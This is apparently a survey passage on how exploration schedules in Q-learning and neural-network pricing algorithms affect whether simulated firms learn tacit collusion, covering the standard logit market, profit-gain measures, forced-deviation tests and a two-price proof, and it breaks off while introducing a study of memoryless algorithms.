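# How exploration in learning algorithms affects whether pricing algorithms collude

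## How pricing algorithms explore and how collusion is measured

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a firm's prices. Some programs follow a fixed rule, such as staying a little below the cheapest rival. Others learn by recording what earlier prices earned and adjusting their prices accordingly. The software is common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

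Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements between firms. Firms can also keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is much harder to address under competition law. In simulations, learning algorithms often end up charging prices well above the competitive level, even though they never communicate and nobody has instructed them to cooperate. Researchers disagree about whether this is collusion or a failure to learn, and much of the disagreement is about how the algorithms explore.

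Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn how profitable they are. An algorithm that always charged the price with the best record so far might never try a more profitable one, but trying other prices costs profit in the meantime. In most of the simulations, the researcher settles this trade-off by fixing in advance how the algorithm experiments, how often and for how long.

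### The standard market

Most of the studies use one simulated market or a close relative of it. Two firms set prices at the same moment, period after period, and leave the choice to an algorithm. After each period the algorithm receives both prices and its own firm's profit. It has no demand curve to work from and no information about the rival's program. The two products are similar but not identical, and customers may also buy nothing. A logit formula, standard in empirical work on demand, gives each firm's share of the customers:

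$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+1}$$

Here $p_i$ is firm $i$'s price, $a$ is the quality of the products, and $\mu$ measures how different customers consider the products to be. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. With a cost of $c$ per unit, the firm earns $(p_i-c)\,q_i$. The usual values are $a=2$, $c=1$ and $\mu=0.25$, which later papers have mostly kept so that their results are comparable.

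Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the one-shot equilibrium price, neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the two firms' joint profit is as large as possible. When both firms charge the same price, the one-shot equilibrium price satisfies $p=c+\mu/(1-q)$ and the monopoly price satisfies $p=c+\mu/(1-2q)$. The formulas differ because a customer who switches to the other firm is a loss to one firm but not to the pair. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) gives a one-shot price of 1.473, at which each firm earns 0.223, and a monopoly price of 1.925, at which each earns 0.337. Any price above 1.473 is supra-competitive.

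If the firms could choose only between these two prices, one firm's profit would be as follows.

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.473** | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| **Firm charges 1.925** | 0.118 | 0.337 |

Each firm earns more by charging the lower price, whatever its rival does, but both earn more if they both charge the higher price than if they both charge the lower one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and several theoretical papers reduce the market to a two-action game of this kind. The incentive to undercut is stronger when firms have more prices to choose from. If the rival charges 1.925, a firm's most profitable price is about 1.66, which earns it 0.412 and the rival 0.201.

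Other studies assume identical products, so the cheaper firm takes every customer. The competitive price then equals cost, or is one step above it when firms must pick from a list of prices.

### Q-learning

Most of this work uses Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an unchanging environment. The algorithm keeps a table of Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ estimates the long-run payoff of charging price $a$ when the situation, or state, is $s$. The table has to be finite, so the researcher gives the algorithm a list of allowed prices. Calvano and colleagues used 15 equally spaced prices, from just below the one-shot price to just above the monopoly price.

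Suppose the algorithm charges $a$ in state $s$, earns profit $\pi$, and finds itself in state $s'$. It then revises one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The term in brackets estimates the value of the price just charged as the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best entry in the new state. If the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best entry in the new state is 5.20, with $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$, then the term in brackets is $0.30+0.95\times5.20=5.24$. The new estimate is $0.85\times5.00+0.15\times5.24=5.036$, which is 15 percent of the way from the old estimate to 5.24.

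The learning rate, $\alpha$, is the weight given to a new observation. A high rate lets the algorithm adapt quickly, but it also makes the algorithm lose old information quickly, which is harmful when much of what it observes is noise. With a low rate, the arbitrary starting values influence estimates for longer. At $\alpha=0.25$, the starting value still accounts for more than 30 percent of an estimate after four updates. At $\alpha=0.15$, its share falls to about 4 percent after twenty updates.

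The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. A myopic algorithm has $\delta=0$ and tracks only current profit. At $\delta=0.95$, earning the one-shot profit of 0.223 for ever is worth 4.46, and earning the monopoly profit for ever is worth 6.75, so estimates around 5 are realistic. Changing $\delta$ also changes how fast the algorithm learns. In the worked step, 4.94 of the 5.24 came from the existing table and only 0.30 from the market. Calvano and colleagues put the effective weight of new information, loosely, at $\alpha(1-\delta)$, which is 0.0075 here.

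Memory determines what the state contains. With one period of memory, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 such pairs, so the algorithm has 3,375 entries to estimate (225 × 15). A memoryless algorithm has no states and just 15 entries, one per price. It cannot respond to the rival's past prices, so it cannot punish a price cut. Calzolari (2026), in *AI and Competition in Agentic Markets*, sorts pricing algorithms into four classes: fixed rules, learning but myopic, learning and forward-looking, and learning and forward-looking with memory.

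Ordinary Q-learning is asynchronous: it revises only the entry for the price it has just charged. A synchronous algorithm revises the entries for all prices every period. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, write the memoryless version as

$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha\left[u(a,p_{\text{rival}})+\delta\max_{a'}Q(a')\right]\quad\text{for every price }a,$$

where $u(a,p_{\text{rival}})$ is the profit that price $a$ would have earned against the price the rival actually charged. Say both firms charge 1.925. An asynchronous algorithm records 0.337 for that price and learns nothing about any other. A synchronous one also works out that 1.66 would have earned 0.412, and moves that estimate accordingly. In effect it explores on paper, at no cost in profit. But someone has to supply it with enough knowledge of demand to calculate profits it never received, and a firm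 new to a market may not have that.

### Ways of exploring

The simplest rule is the greedy one, which never explores and always charges the price with the highest estimated value. Unless its starting estimates lead it to try other prices, a greedy algorithm can keep charging the first price that does reasonably well forever.

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the algorithm chooses a price uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise charges the price with the highest estimate. Some papers hold $\varepsilon$ constant, including *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026). Others let it decay, usually as $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$, so that the algorithm starts by choosing prices entirely at random and eventually almost always charges the one with the highest estimate. In the case that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, $\beta$ was $4\times10^{-6}$,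 which means that $\varepsilon$ halves about every 173,000 periods and reaches 1 percent after about 1.15 million. Over the whole run, random exploration alone visits each of the 3,375 entries in the table of estimates only about 20 times.

Boltzmann exploration, also called logit exploration, makes better-looking prices more likely:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(a')/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. When $T$ is near zero, the rule is almost greedy, and when $T$ is high, all prices are about equally likely. Like $\varepsilon$, the temperature can fall over time. For example, an algorithm's estimates for three prices might be 10, 9.5 and 8.

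| Rule | Estimate 10 | Estimate 9.5 | Estimate 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Boltzmann, $T=0.5$ | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Boltzmann, $T=5$ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Epsilon-greedy exploration tries the price with a nearly optimal estimated profit and the one with a much lower estimate equally often. Boltzmann exploration at temperature 0.5 tries the first price twenty times as often as the second. This saves money if the low estimate is correct, but if it comes from an unlucky early trial, the algorithm will take a long time to correct it. The Boltzmann probabilities also depend on the gaps between estimates in units of profit, so the same temperature can produce a lot of exploration in one market and hardly any in another.

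Optimistic initialisation makes an algorithm explore without randomness. The researcher sets every initial estimate far too high, and the algorithm always charges the price with the highest estimate. Suppose a myopic algorithm has a learning rate of one half and chooses among three prices whose true payoffs are 10, 9.5 and 8, with all three estimates starting at 20. Charging the first price lowers its estimate to 15. The algorithm then tries the second, whose estimate falls to 14.75, and the third, whose estimate falls to 14, before returning to the first. It keeps switching until the estimates for the two worse prices are below 10, after which it always charges the first price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used this method in simulations described in a later section. It works well when payoffs are fixed, but Sutton and Barto warn against it in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning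 when payoffs change, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion*.

Upper-confidence-bound rules come from the study of bandit algorithms, which choose among fixed options and treat each one's payoff as if no rival were reacting. The UCB1 rule charges the price with the highest value of

$$\bar\pi_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar\pi_a$ is the average profit from price $a$ so far (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), $n_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and $t$ is the number of periods. After 100 periods, a price with an average of 0.6 over 80 trials scores 0.94. A price with an average of 0.2 over five trials scores 1.56, and so it gets another trial. The bonus shrinks with each one. Chance plays no part in the rule: the same history of profits always leads to the same next price, apart from ties. *Online Optimization Algorithms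 in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) compares bandits of this kind with epsilon-greedy bandits at a constant rate and with Q-learning at a decaying one.

Newer algorithms learn how much to randomize. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studies soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with two neural networks. One network estimates payoffs. The other takes last period's prices and outputs a bell curve from which the algorithm draws its next price. Training rewards profit plus a bonus for keeping the curve wide, and the weight on the bonus rises whenever average randomness drops below a target. The algorithm can therefore experiment little where one price is clearly best and keep experimenting after price pairs it has rarely seen, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration applies the same rate everywhere. Each observation also shifts the estimates for nearby prices,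 which brings the method closer to synchronous updating, but without built-in knowledge of demand.

### Exploring against a rival that also learns

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learning algorithm in a fixed environment finds the best policy under certain conditions. Roughly, it is enough that the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state while its overall rate of exploration falls to zero.

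No such general guarantee exists when the rival is learning too, because the quantity each algorithm is estimating keeps changing. In the standard market, a price of 1.925 earns 0.337 if the rival also charges 1.925, 0.201 if the rival has cut to 1.66, and 0.118 if the rival is at the one-shot price. An algorithm that tried 1.925 while the rival was charging less has a low estimate for that price. Under asynchronous updating, the estimate stays low until the algorithm charges 1.925 again, even if the rival changed its pricing long ago. A greedy algorithm corrects estimates that are too high sooner, because a high estimate leads it to charge the price and collect new evidence.

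Each firm's experiments also disturb the other's. If both explore at a rate of 0.1, at least one of them draws its price at random in 19 percent of periods, and the other's profit in those periods is a poor guide to how its rival normally prices. Calvano and colleagues (2020) describe this as an externality, because more exploration improves one algorithm's information but adds noise to its rival's. There can therefore be too much exploration, even for a firm that does not care about short-run losses. In their simulations, the algorithms settled only once experimentation had nearly ended.

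Frick gives another reason why timing matters. Punishment deters a price cut only if the rival's price responds to the cut. A rival that prices at random does not respond, so an algorithm facing one has no collusive strategy to learn. It can learn a collusive strategy only when both algorithms are mostly following their estimates, which happens late in a decaying exploration schedule.

### Measuring collusion

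The usual summary of an outcome is the profit gain. Let $\pi_N$ stand for a firm's profit at the one-shot equilibrium, $\pi_M$ for its profit at the monopoly price, and $\bar\pi$ for the average profit per firm once prices have settled. The profit gain is the share of the distance from the first to the second that the firms have covered:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

A value of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. In the standard market, an average profit of 0.32 gives $(0.32-0.223)/(0.337-0.223)$, or about 0.85. The test for whether the algorithms have settled is a convention. Calvano and colleagues stopped a run when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods.

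A modest rise in price produces a large profit gain, because profit climbs steeply just above the one-shot price and flattens out near the monopoly price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) gives an example using the usual neutral starting table, which assumes a rival that prices at random. The best price according to that table is only a quarter of the way from the one-shot price to the monopoly price, but if both firms charged it without learning anything, the profit gain would already be 0.39. Frick likewise gives a benchmark of about 0.40 for firms that price uniformly at random. The gain also depends on the list of allowed prices. With 15 prices, rounding the one-shot price up to the next one on the list yields a gain of about 0.12. A gain of 0.3 or 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of coordination, though 0.85 is much harder to get by accident.

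Researchers use a forced-deviation test to find out why neither firm cuts its price, which even a gain of 0.85 does not show. They switch off learning and let the two algorithms run until prices are steady. Then they force one algorithm to charge a lower price for a single period, usually the price that earns the most against the rival's current price. Afterwards both algorithms follow their learned strategies again, and the researchers track prices and add up the deviating firm's discounted profits. If the rival keeps its price high, the algorithm had failed to find a profitable price cut. If the rival also cuts its price and the deviating firm earns less than it would have without the deviation, punishment is keeping the price high.

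A mild punishment is enough to deter a price cut. In the standard market, a firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 gains 0.074 in profit. If the next period is then played at the one-shot price, the firm loses 0.115, which is worth 0.109 today at a discount factor of 0.95 and so exceeds the gain. If the punishment lasted forever, it would deter the cut at any discount factor above about 0.4.

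A test with one price cut cannot rule out that a different cut would have been profitable, so Calvano and colleagues repeated the test for every possible price cut. In a more demanding check, they held the rival's learned strategy fixed, calculated the best possible reply to it, and measured how much more profit the algorithm could have earned by playing that reply. If neither algorithm could have earned more, the pair is in equilibrium, at least along the path that prices actually follow.

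These tests help apply a distinction that Calvano and colleagues drew in their 2023 paper. Collusion is genuine when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious when prices stay high because the algorithms are missing a profitable price cut. Memoryless and myopic algorithms can produce only spurious collusion, because a memoryless algorithm cannot punish a rival and a myopic one gives no weight to future losses. High prices from either are a sign that learning has gone wrong. Customers pay the same whether collusion is genuine or spurious, but the outlook differs because a firm has a reason to replace an algorithm that misses easy profit, whereas replacing one that colludes successfully would bring it no such gain.

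### Competing explanations

In the standard market, Calvano and colleagues obtained profit gains of 0.7 to 0.9 across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) replicated the study by translating its code into another programming language and obtained the same range. Researchers agree that the algorithms reach high prices but disagree about why, both in this market and in simpler settings where the algorithms have no memory.

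One explanation for high prices is that the algorithms learn to collude. Through long exploration, they discover that price cuts bring retaliation and that high prices last, and they end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. Another explanation is that the algorithms stop exploring too early, or explore in the wrong way, and so don't discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that algorithms that cannot punish price cuts may still settle on high prices.

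A third line of work looks at how the two algorithms' errors come to match. Each algorithm's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together even though they run independently. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Related work by Hansen, Misra and Pai, and by Lambin, looks at the price experiments themselves. If the firms happen to test high prices at the same time, each records the profit from a high price when its rival's price is also high, and seldom the much lower profit when its rival's price is low, so each overestimates how profitable high prices are.

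More than one of these mechanisms may be at work, and the balance may differ between algorithms with memory and those without. It is also unclear whether any of them would operate outside a simulation. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria for them to matter to a firm's objective, and that it reaches them only if competitors run the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. In their view, this degree of synchronisation suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

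## The case that algorithms learn to collude by exploring

An algorithm that remembers last period's prices can charge a low price if its rival undercut it and a high price if its rival kept its price high. No programmer has to write this rule if the algorithm can find it by trying enough prices in enough situations. On this view, high prices are a sign that the algorithm has learned successfully, and exploration makes that learning possible.

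This view began with two simulation studies. Calvano and colleagues used the standard market, where both firms set prices simultaneously, while Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had the firms take turns. Earlier simulations had also produced high prices, but these two studies tested the strategies behind them.

### How the algorithms respond to a price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. In each session, a new pair of algorithms began with the neutral starting table and played until their strategies stopped changing. In the case they examined most closely, with a learning rate of 0.15 and $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, the profit gain averaged 0.85.

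The pairs reached this level in different ways. In 64 percent of sessions both firms ended up with constant prices, though the two firms charged the same price in fewer than half of these sessions. In the other sessions prices cycled, usually between two pairs of prices. In about half of all sessions, each algorithm's strategy was a best reply to the other's along the path that prices followed. The rest came close, and averaged over all sessions, an algorithm earned only 0.2 percent less than a best reply would have.

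When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the rival lowered its own price in the next. Both then raised their prices gradually and usually reached the old level within five to seven periods. Even the cut that earned the most in the short run left the deviating firm worse off overall in more than 95 percent of cases.

For example, suppose two firms have settled on a price of 1.78, as happened in almost a fifth of the sessions that ended with equal prices. Each firm earns 0.323 per period. If one firm cuts its price to about 1.61, it earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. In the next period the rival charges about 1.54, and the deviating firm charges roughly the same. Each then earns about 0.250, so the deviating firm loses 0.073, more than twice what it gained. It loses more profit as prices slowly climb back. Forced cuts lowered the deviating firm's discounted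 profit by 3 to 4 percent on average.

Some details of the price path are hard to explain unless the low prices are a punishment. When the forced cut was small, both algorithms went below it in the following period before raising their prices again. They would not have done this if they were merely drifting back to their earlier prices. The deviating algorithm also charged a low price as soon as it regained control of its price, even though its rival's last price had still been high. Across all the settings in the study, profit gains tended to be higher where the rival's response was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76.

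High prices also mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. Without memory, the algorithms' profit gain was only slightly above the 0.12 that rounding alone can produce. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, which gives future losses little weight, the gain fell to 0.16. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms learn roughly competitive prices when nothing else is an equilibrium, so the high prices in the main experiment must come from more sophisticated strategies.

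Exploration also seems to shape how the algorithms punish price cuts. Textbook models of collusion often use a grim trigger strategy, in which a single price cut ends cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues never observed this strategy. While algorithms are still experimenting, one of them will eventually cut its price at random. If both used grim trigger strategies, their prices would then stay low until joint experiments happened to restore cooperation. The strategies the algorithms learned could recover from such accidents. In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from any of the 225 possible price pairs.

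Klein found similar behaviour in a market with different timing. Two firms sell identical products and take turns setting prices, so each price stays in force for two periods. Each firm responds only to its rival's current price, which is enough to react to a price cut because the cut is still in force when the firm's turn comes. With seven prices to choose from, each algorithm has a table of just 49 entries. Exploration falls from 100 percent to 0.1 percent by the midpoint of a 500,000-period run, so each firm makes about 18,000 random moves.

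Of Klein's 1,000 runs, 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither algorithm could have done better against the other's strategy. In 241 of them, the firms earned the highest possible joint profit. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in these 241 runs, prices spiralled downwards, that firm lost more than it had gained, and after a few periods the price jumped back to the monopoly level.

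With 25 prices instead of seven, the algorithms almost never reached an equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps until one firm raised its price sharply, and then they began falling again. The same firm made the increase each time and earned less than its rival. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but most of these runs were not collusion in Klein's sense, because at least one algorithm could have done better. Klein's equilibrium result therefore depends on a short list of prices. In the simultaneous market, Calvano and colleagues still obtained a profit gain of 0.70 when they allowed 100 prices.

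### Why exploration must be ample and then fade

The update rule shows why a rival that prices at random offers an algorithm no collusive strategy to learn. The future is worth the same amount $V$ whatever the firm charges now, so the value of a price $a$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a,p_{\text{rival}})\right]+\delta V,$$

and the ranking of prices depends only on current profit. More exploration of this kind makes the estimates more accurate, but it can't reveal a punishment that doesn't exist. Frick illustrates the problem with some arithmetic. If the algorithms chose at random all the time, 67,500 periods would be enough to visit each entry of the standard table 20 times on average. In practice the algorithms need about a million periods, because they must also spend enough time following their estimates.

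Once the rival mostly follows its estimates, its next price depends on the prices both firms just charged. If the algorithm cuts its own price, it raises its current profit but moves to a state in which the rival charges less. The update rule accounts for both effects, the first through the profit and the second through the highest estimate in the new state. For this to work, the algorithm must still try price cuts and have reasonable estimates for the states that follow them.

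The decay rate fixes how much exploration there is in total. With $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$, the expected number of random moves per firm is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}e^{-\beta t}\approx\frac{1}{\beta}=250{,}000\quad\text{for }\beta=4\times10^{-6}.$$

In half of these periods the rival is also choosing at random. To reach an entry in the table purely by chance takes three random draws: both firms' prices in one period, which determine the state, and the firm's own price in the next. All three occur with probability of about $e^{-3\beta t}$, and they can lead to any of the 3,375 entries. The expected number of visits per entry is therefore

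$$\frac{1}{3\beta}\times\frac{1}{3{,}375}=\frac{83{,}333}{3{,}375}\approx25.$$

Calvano and colleagues put the figure at about 20. Their formula gives 21.5, which is the simple count multiplied by $(14/15)^2$. The extra factor appears to exclude random draws that land on the price the algorithm would have chosen anyway.

About 90 percent of these visits happen in the first 192,000 periods, when each firm still chooses at random at least 46 percent of the time. The entries reached only by random choice therefore contain little information about how a rival punishes. This is consistent with another of the study's results, that the algorithms very rarely played best replies in all 225 states, even when they played them along the path that prices followed.

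An algorithm can learn about punishment from its later experiments. The exploration rate falls below 10 percent after about 576,000 periods. From then on, each firm still makes 25,000 random moves, and in roughly 24,000 of those periods its rival is choosing prices based on its own estimates. This gives each firm about 1,600 trials of each price. If the firms have settled on high prices by then, many of these trials are price cuts that the rival answers with its learned strategy. A slowly decaying exploration schedule thus gives the algorithm rough estimates for the whole table early on and many tests of price cuts later.

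Calvano and colleagues tested a grid of 100 learning rates, from 0.025 to 0.25, and 100 decay rates. With the fastest decay, $\beta=2\times10^{-5}$, each firm makes 50,000 random moves and visits each entry by chance about four times, which they consider barely enough for decent learning. With the slowest, each firm makes about five million random moves and visits each entry about 450 times. The algorithms seldom reached an equilibrium when exploration faded quickly, but did so much more often when it faded slowly. They took about 400,000 periods to settle with little exploration and several million with a great deal.

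Profits depended much less on exploration. The gain was at least 0.7 everywhere on the grid and tended to be highest when both the learning rate and the decay rate were low, though lowering either too far reduced it again. Profits were high even where equilibria were rare, and the correlation between profit gain and equilibrium play across the grid was only 0.12. The grid is therefore better evidence that exploration makes high prices stable than that it raises prices. But even with little exploration, the algorithms' mistakes were small. Their average profit was within 1.2 percent of what a best reply would have earned at every point on the grid, and punishment appeared throughout.

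Tests with three firms link exploration to profits more directly. Adding a third firm increases the table to about 50,000 entries. With the same decay rate, each entry is explored far less, and the profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.64. When Calvano and colleagues slowed the decay and lowered the learning rate to match, the gain rose to about 0.75, and the algorithms reached an equilibrium more often.

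In another test, the researchers separated algorithms that had learned together and paired them with new rivals. With exploration switched off, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, so little of the coordination carried over to a new partner. Profits then partly recovered, in less than a tenth of the original learning time. When the researchers switched exploration back on, profits returned to their original level. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reaffirmed that algorithms with random exploration learn genuine collusion.

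### Exploring where the estimates are uncertain

Random exploration is slow because most of its trials are in situations that rarely matter. Frick tested whether soft actor-critic, the neural-network method described in the previous section, could learn to collude sooner by exploring more selectively. It learns how widely to experiment after each pair of prices. In 100 runs of the standard market, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose, and some pairs of algorithms had learned to punish price cuts by period 50,000. That is about a twentieth of the time Q-learning needs, but still about six years at one price per hour.

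After 50,000 periods, Frick applied the forced-deviation test to each firm in turn. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. In those tests, the rival also cut its price for one period, and both firms then gradually returned to their old prices. Most of the unprofitable cuts stayed unprofitable when Frick repeated them for five periods.

So an algorithm can learn far faster than Q-learning to punish price cuts, without a model of demand or instructions to collude, but it doesn't do so reliably. The mean profit gain was about 0.30, with runs ranging from 0.10 to 0.60, which is below the 0.40 that two firms would achieve by pricing at random. Average profits therefore give no sign of coordination, and the evidence for collusion comes from the minority of tests in which price cuts were unprofitable.

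Even that share needs to be read with care, because it was higher, at 41 percent, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At such prices, a firm has little to gain from a cut, whether or not its rival punishes it. Frick also reports that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but this figure is an average over 100 periods. If both firms charge the same price and have a profit gain of 0.30, that price is about 1.56. An unpunished cut from that price would raise profit by about 1 percent in one period, or 0.01 percent over 100 periods. Low prices would produce gains this small even if the rival never responded, so the small gains are not evidence that the punishment nearly worked.

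Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another neural-network method, which learns only from data generated by its current strategy. It was much faster and more profitable than soft actor-critic, reaching profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods. But the collusion was spurious, because the algorithms charged high prices whatever the rival did. A rival could have undercut them without being punished.

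### A proof for two prices

Simulations can show that algorithms learn to punish price cuts, but they do not explain why two learners would move away from low prices. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that they can do so when there are only two prices. The proof covers ordinary Q-learning with one period of memory and assumes self-play, in which both firms choose prices using the same table of estimates.

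The proof follows the algorithm through three strategies.

| Prices last period | Always low | Lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Low | High | High |
| Both high | Low | Low | High |
| One low, one high | Low | Low | Low |

Two firms that follow win-stay, lose-shift keep their prices high. If one of them cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The strategy is an equilibrium if exploration is rare enough and

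$$\delta>\frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}}.$$

Here $r_{DC}$ is the profit from undercutting a rival that charges the high price, $r_{CC}$ is the profit when both charge the high price, and $r_{DD}$ is the profit when both charge the low price. The numerator is the gain from undercutting, and the denominator is the loss from one period of punishment. In the two-price version of the standard market, the threshold is $(0.368-0.337)/(0.337-0.223)\approx0.27$.

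The first theorem concerns an algorithm that never explores at random. It begins with both firms charging the low price and with a table that ranks the low price first in every situation. The starting estimates must also be suitably optimistic. In the same two-price market with $\delta=0.95$, the conditions are as follows:

- After two low prices, the estimate for the high price must be between 4.46, the value of low prices for ever, and 5.57, the value of alternating between low and high prices.
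- After two high prices, the estimate for the high price must be between 5.57 and 6.75, the value of high prices for ever. It must also exceed the estimate for charging the low price after two low prices.

At first both firms keep charging the low price, and its estimate falls towards 4.46. When it drops below the estimate for the high price, both firms switch. But after two high prices, the low price still has the higher estimate, so the firms alternate between the two. This pushes the estimate for returning to the low price down towards 5.57, until it falls below the estimate for staying at the high price. The firms then keep their prices high, and the estimate for staying high rises towards 6.75.

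This proves that the algorithm can move away from low prices, but not that it learns to punish. One table sets both firms' prices and the algorithm never explores, so the firms always charge the same price. The algorithm therefore never updates its estimates for what to do when the prices differ, and its instruction to charge the low price in that case is left over from the starting table.

A second theorem allows random exploration. If the starting values meet the same conditions and both the exploration rate and the learning rate are small enough, the algorithm reaches either the lose-shift strategy or the win-stay, lose-shift strategy with high probability. The proof limits the number of random moves so that they cannot overturn the starting table's rankings too early. Too much exploration prevents this result. When the algorithms play the lower-ranked action with probability 0.2, win-stay,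 lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium in the study's simulated market, and no run achieved cooperation.

An experiment in the same study comes closer to supporting the claim that exploration teaches punishment. Bertrand and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and trained it for 500 rounds against a random opponent. It learned to always charge the low price, as the argument about random rivals predicts. The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It began charging the high price in all situations, including after the two prices had differed. Around round 6,000, as exploration declined, it learned to punish differing prices by returning to the low price, which completed the win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

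The proof assumes self-play, in which both players share a table. Real rivals would not share one, and Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the proof's main limitation. They cite earlier simulations in which two separate learners moved between several strategies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning algorithms in its simplified market also learned this strategy. Separate learners can therefore reach the outcome the proof describes, but there is no comparable theorem for them.

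### Why the algorithms also punish price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, object to the evidence from forced price cuts because they found that price rises also set off price wars. This is odd if price wars are meant to deter undercutting, because a firm that raises its price alone already loses profit while its rival gains. For example, if a firm raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 and its rival stays at 1.78, the firm's profit falls from 0.323 to 0.262. Epivent and Lambin also found algorithms that settled on outcomes worse than the one-shot equilibrium and punished deviations from those outcomes. If algorithms respond aggressively to any change, a price war after a cut is weaker evidence that they have learned the consequences of price cuts.

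One reply is that firms can punish price rises as well as price cuts in equilibrium, which requires only that no firm can gain by changing its price. Punishing a price rise makes an unprofitable move even less profitable. Epivent and Lambin themselves accept that the behaviour is consistent with equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues had already described their algorithms as coordinating on particular prices and punishing any move away from them. Frick argues that a price rise should be punished too, because it disrupts the equilibrium even if it benefits the rival. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both firms likewise charge the low price after any mismatch, whichever firm caused it. In theory, an equilibrium can even be less profitable than competition, since the threat of still lower profits can keep firms from leaving it.

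The objection still weakens the price path as evidence, because an algorithm that charged a low price in every unfamiliar situation would also appear to punish price cuts. In Calvano and colleagues' results, the rival charged about 1.54 after a cut from 1.78, regardless of the size of the cut, and the starting table already ranks a price of about 1.58 first in every state. Part of the punishment may therefore be left over from early learning, as it is in the first theorem of Bertrand and colleagues. But a leftover response can still deter price cuts, and the algorithms may have learned from their later experiments that undercutting a rival that responds this way is unprofitable.

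## The case that high prices come from too little exploration

The threat of retaliation cannot keep prices high when the algorithms have no memory. Yet memoryless algorithms restricted competition in simulations long before Calvano and colleagues published theirs. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) studied Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market price falls as total output rises. Their Q-learning firms generally produced less than the competitive level, though usually more than a full cartel would. An earlier report, *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006), had derived this kind of cooperation for the prisoner's dilemma under certain assumptions.

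Waltman and Kaymak called the result collusion. Calvano and colleagues were more sceptical, writing that it "may not be collusion but a failure to learn" (quoted in *Artificial Collusion*).

These firms used Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature, which makes such a failure plausible. When one option's estimated value is 0.1 lower than another's, a firm picks it 37 percent as often at a temperature of 0.1, but at a temperature of 0.01 it picks it only about once for every 22,000 times it picks the other. If the temperature falls too fast, the firm all but stops trying an output level that did badly early on, even if that level would now be the most profitable.

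### How an algorithm gets stuck at a high price

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) built a simple market where this can be observed. Two firms sell an identical product that costs 2 per unit to make. Each firm chooses from 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm if its price is at most 10, and the firms split the sale if they charge the same price. In the one-shot equilibria, both firms charge 2.03 or both charge 2.13, while a monopolist would charge 10.

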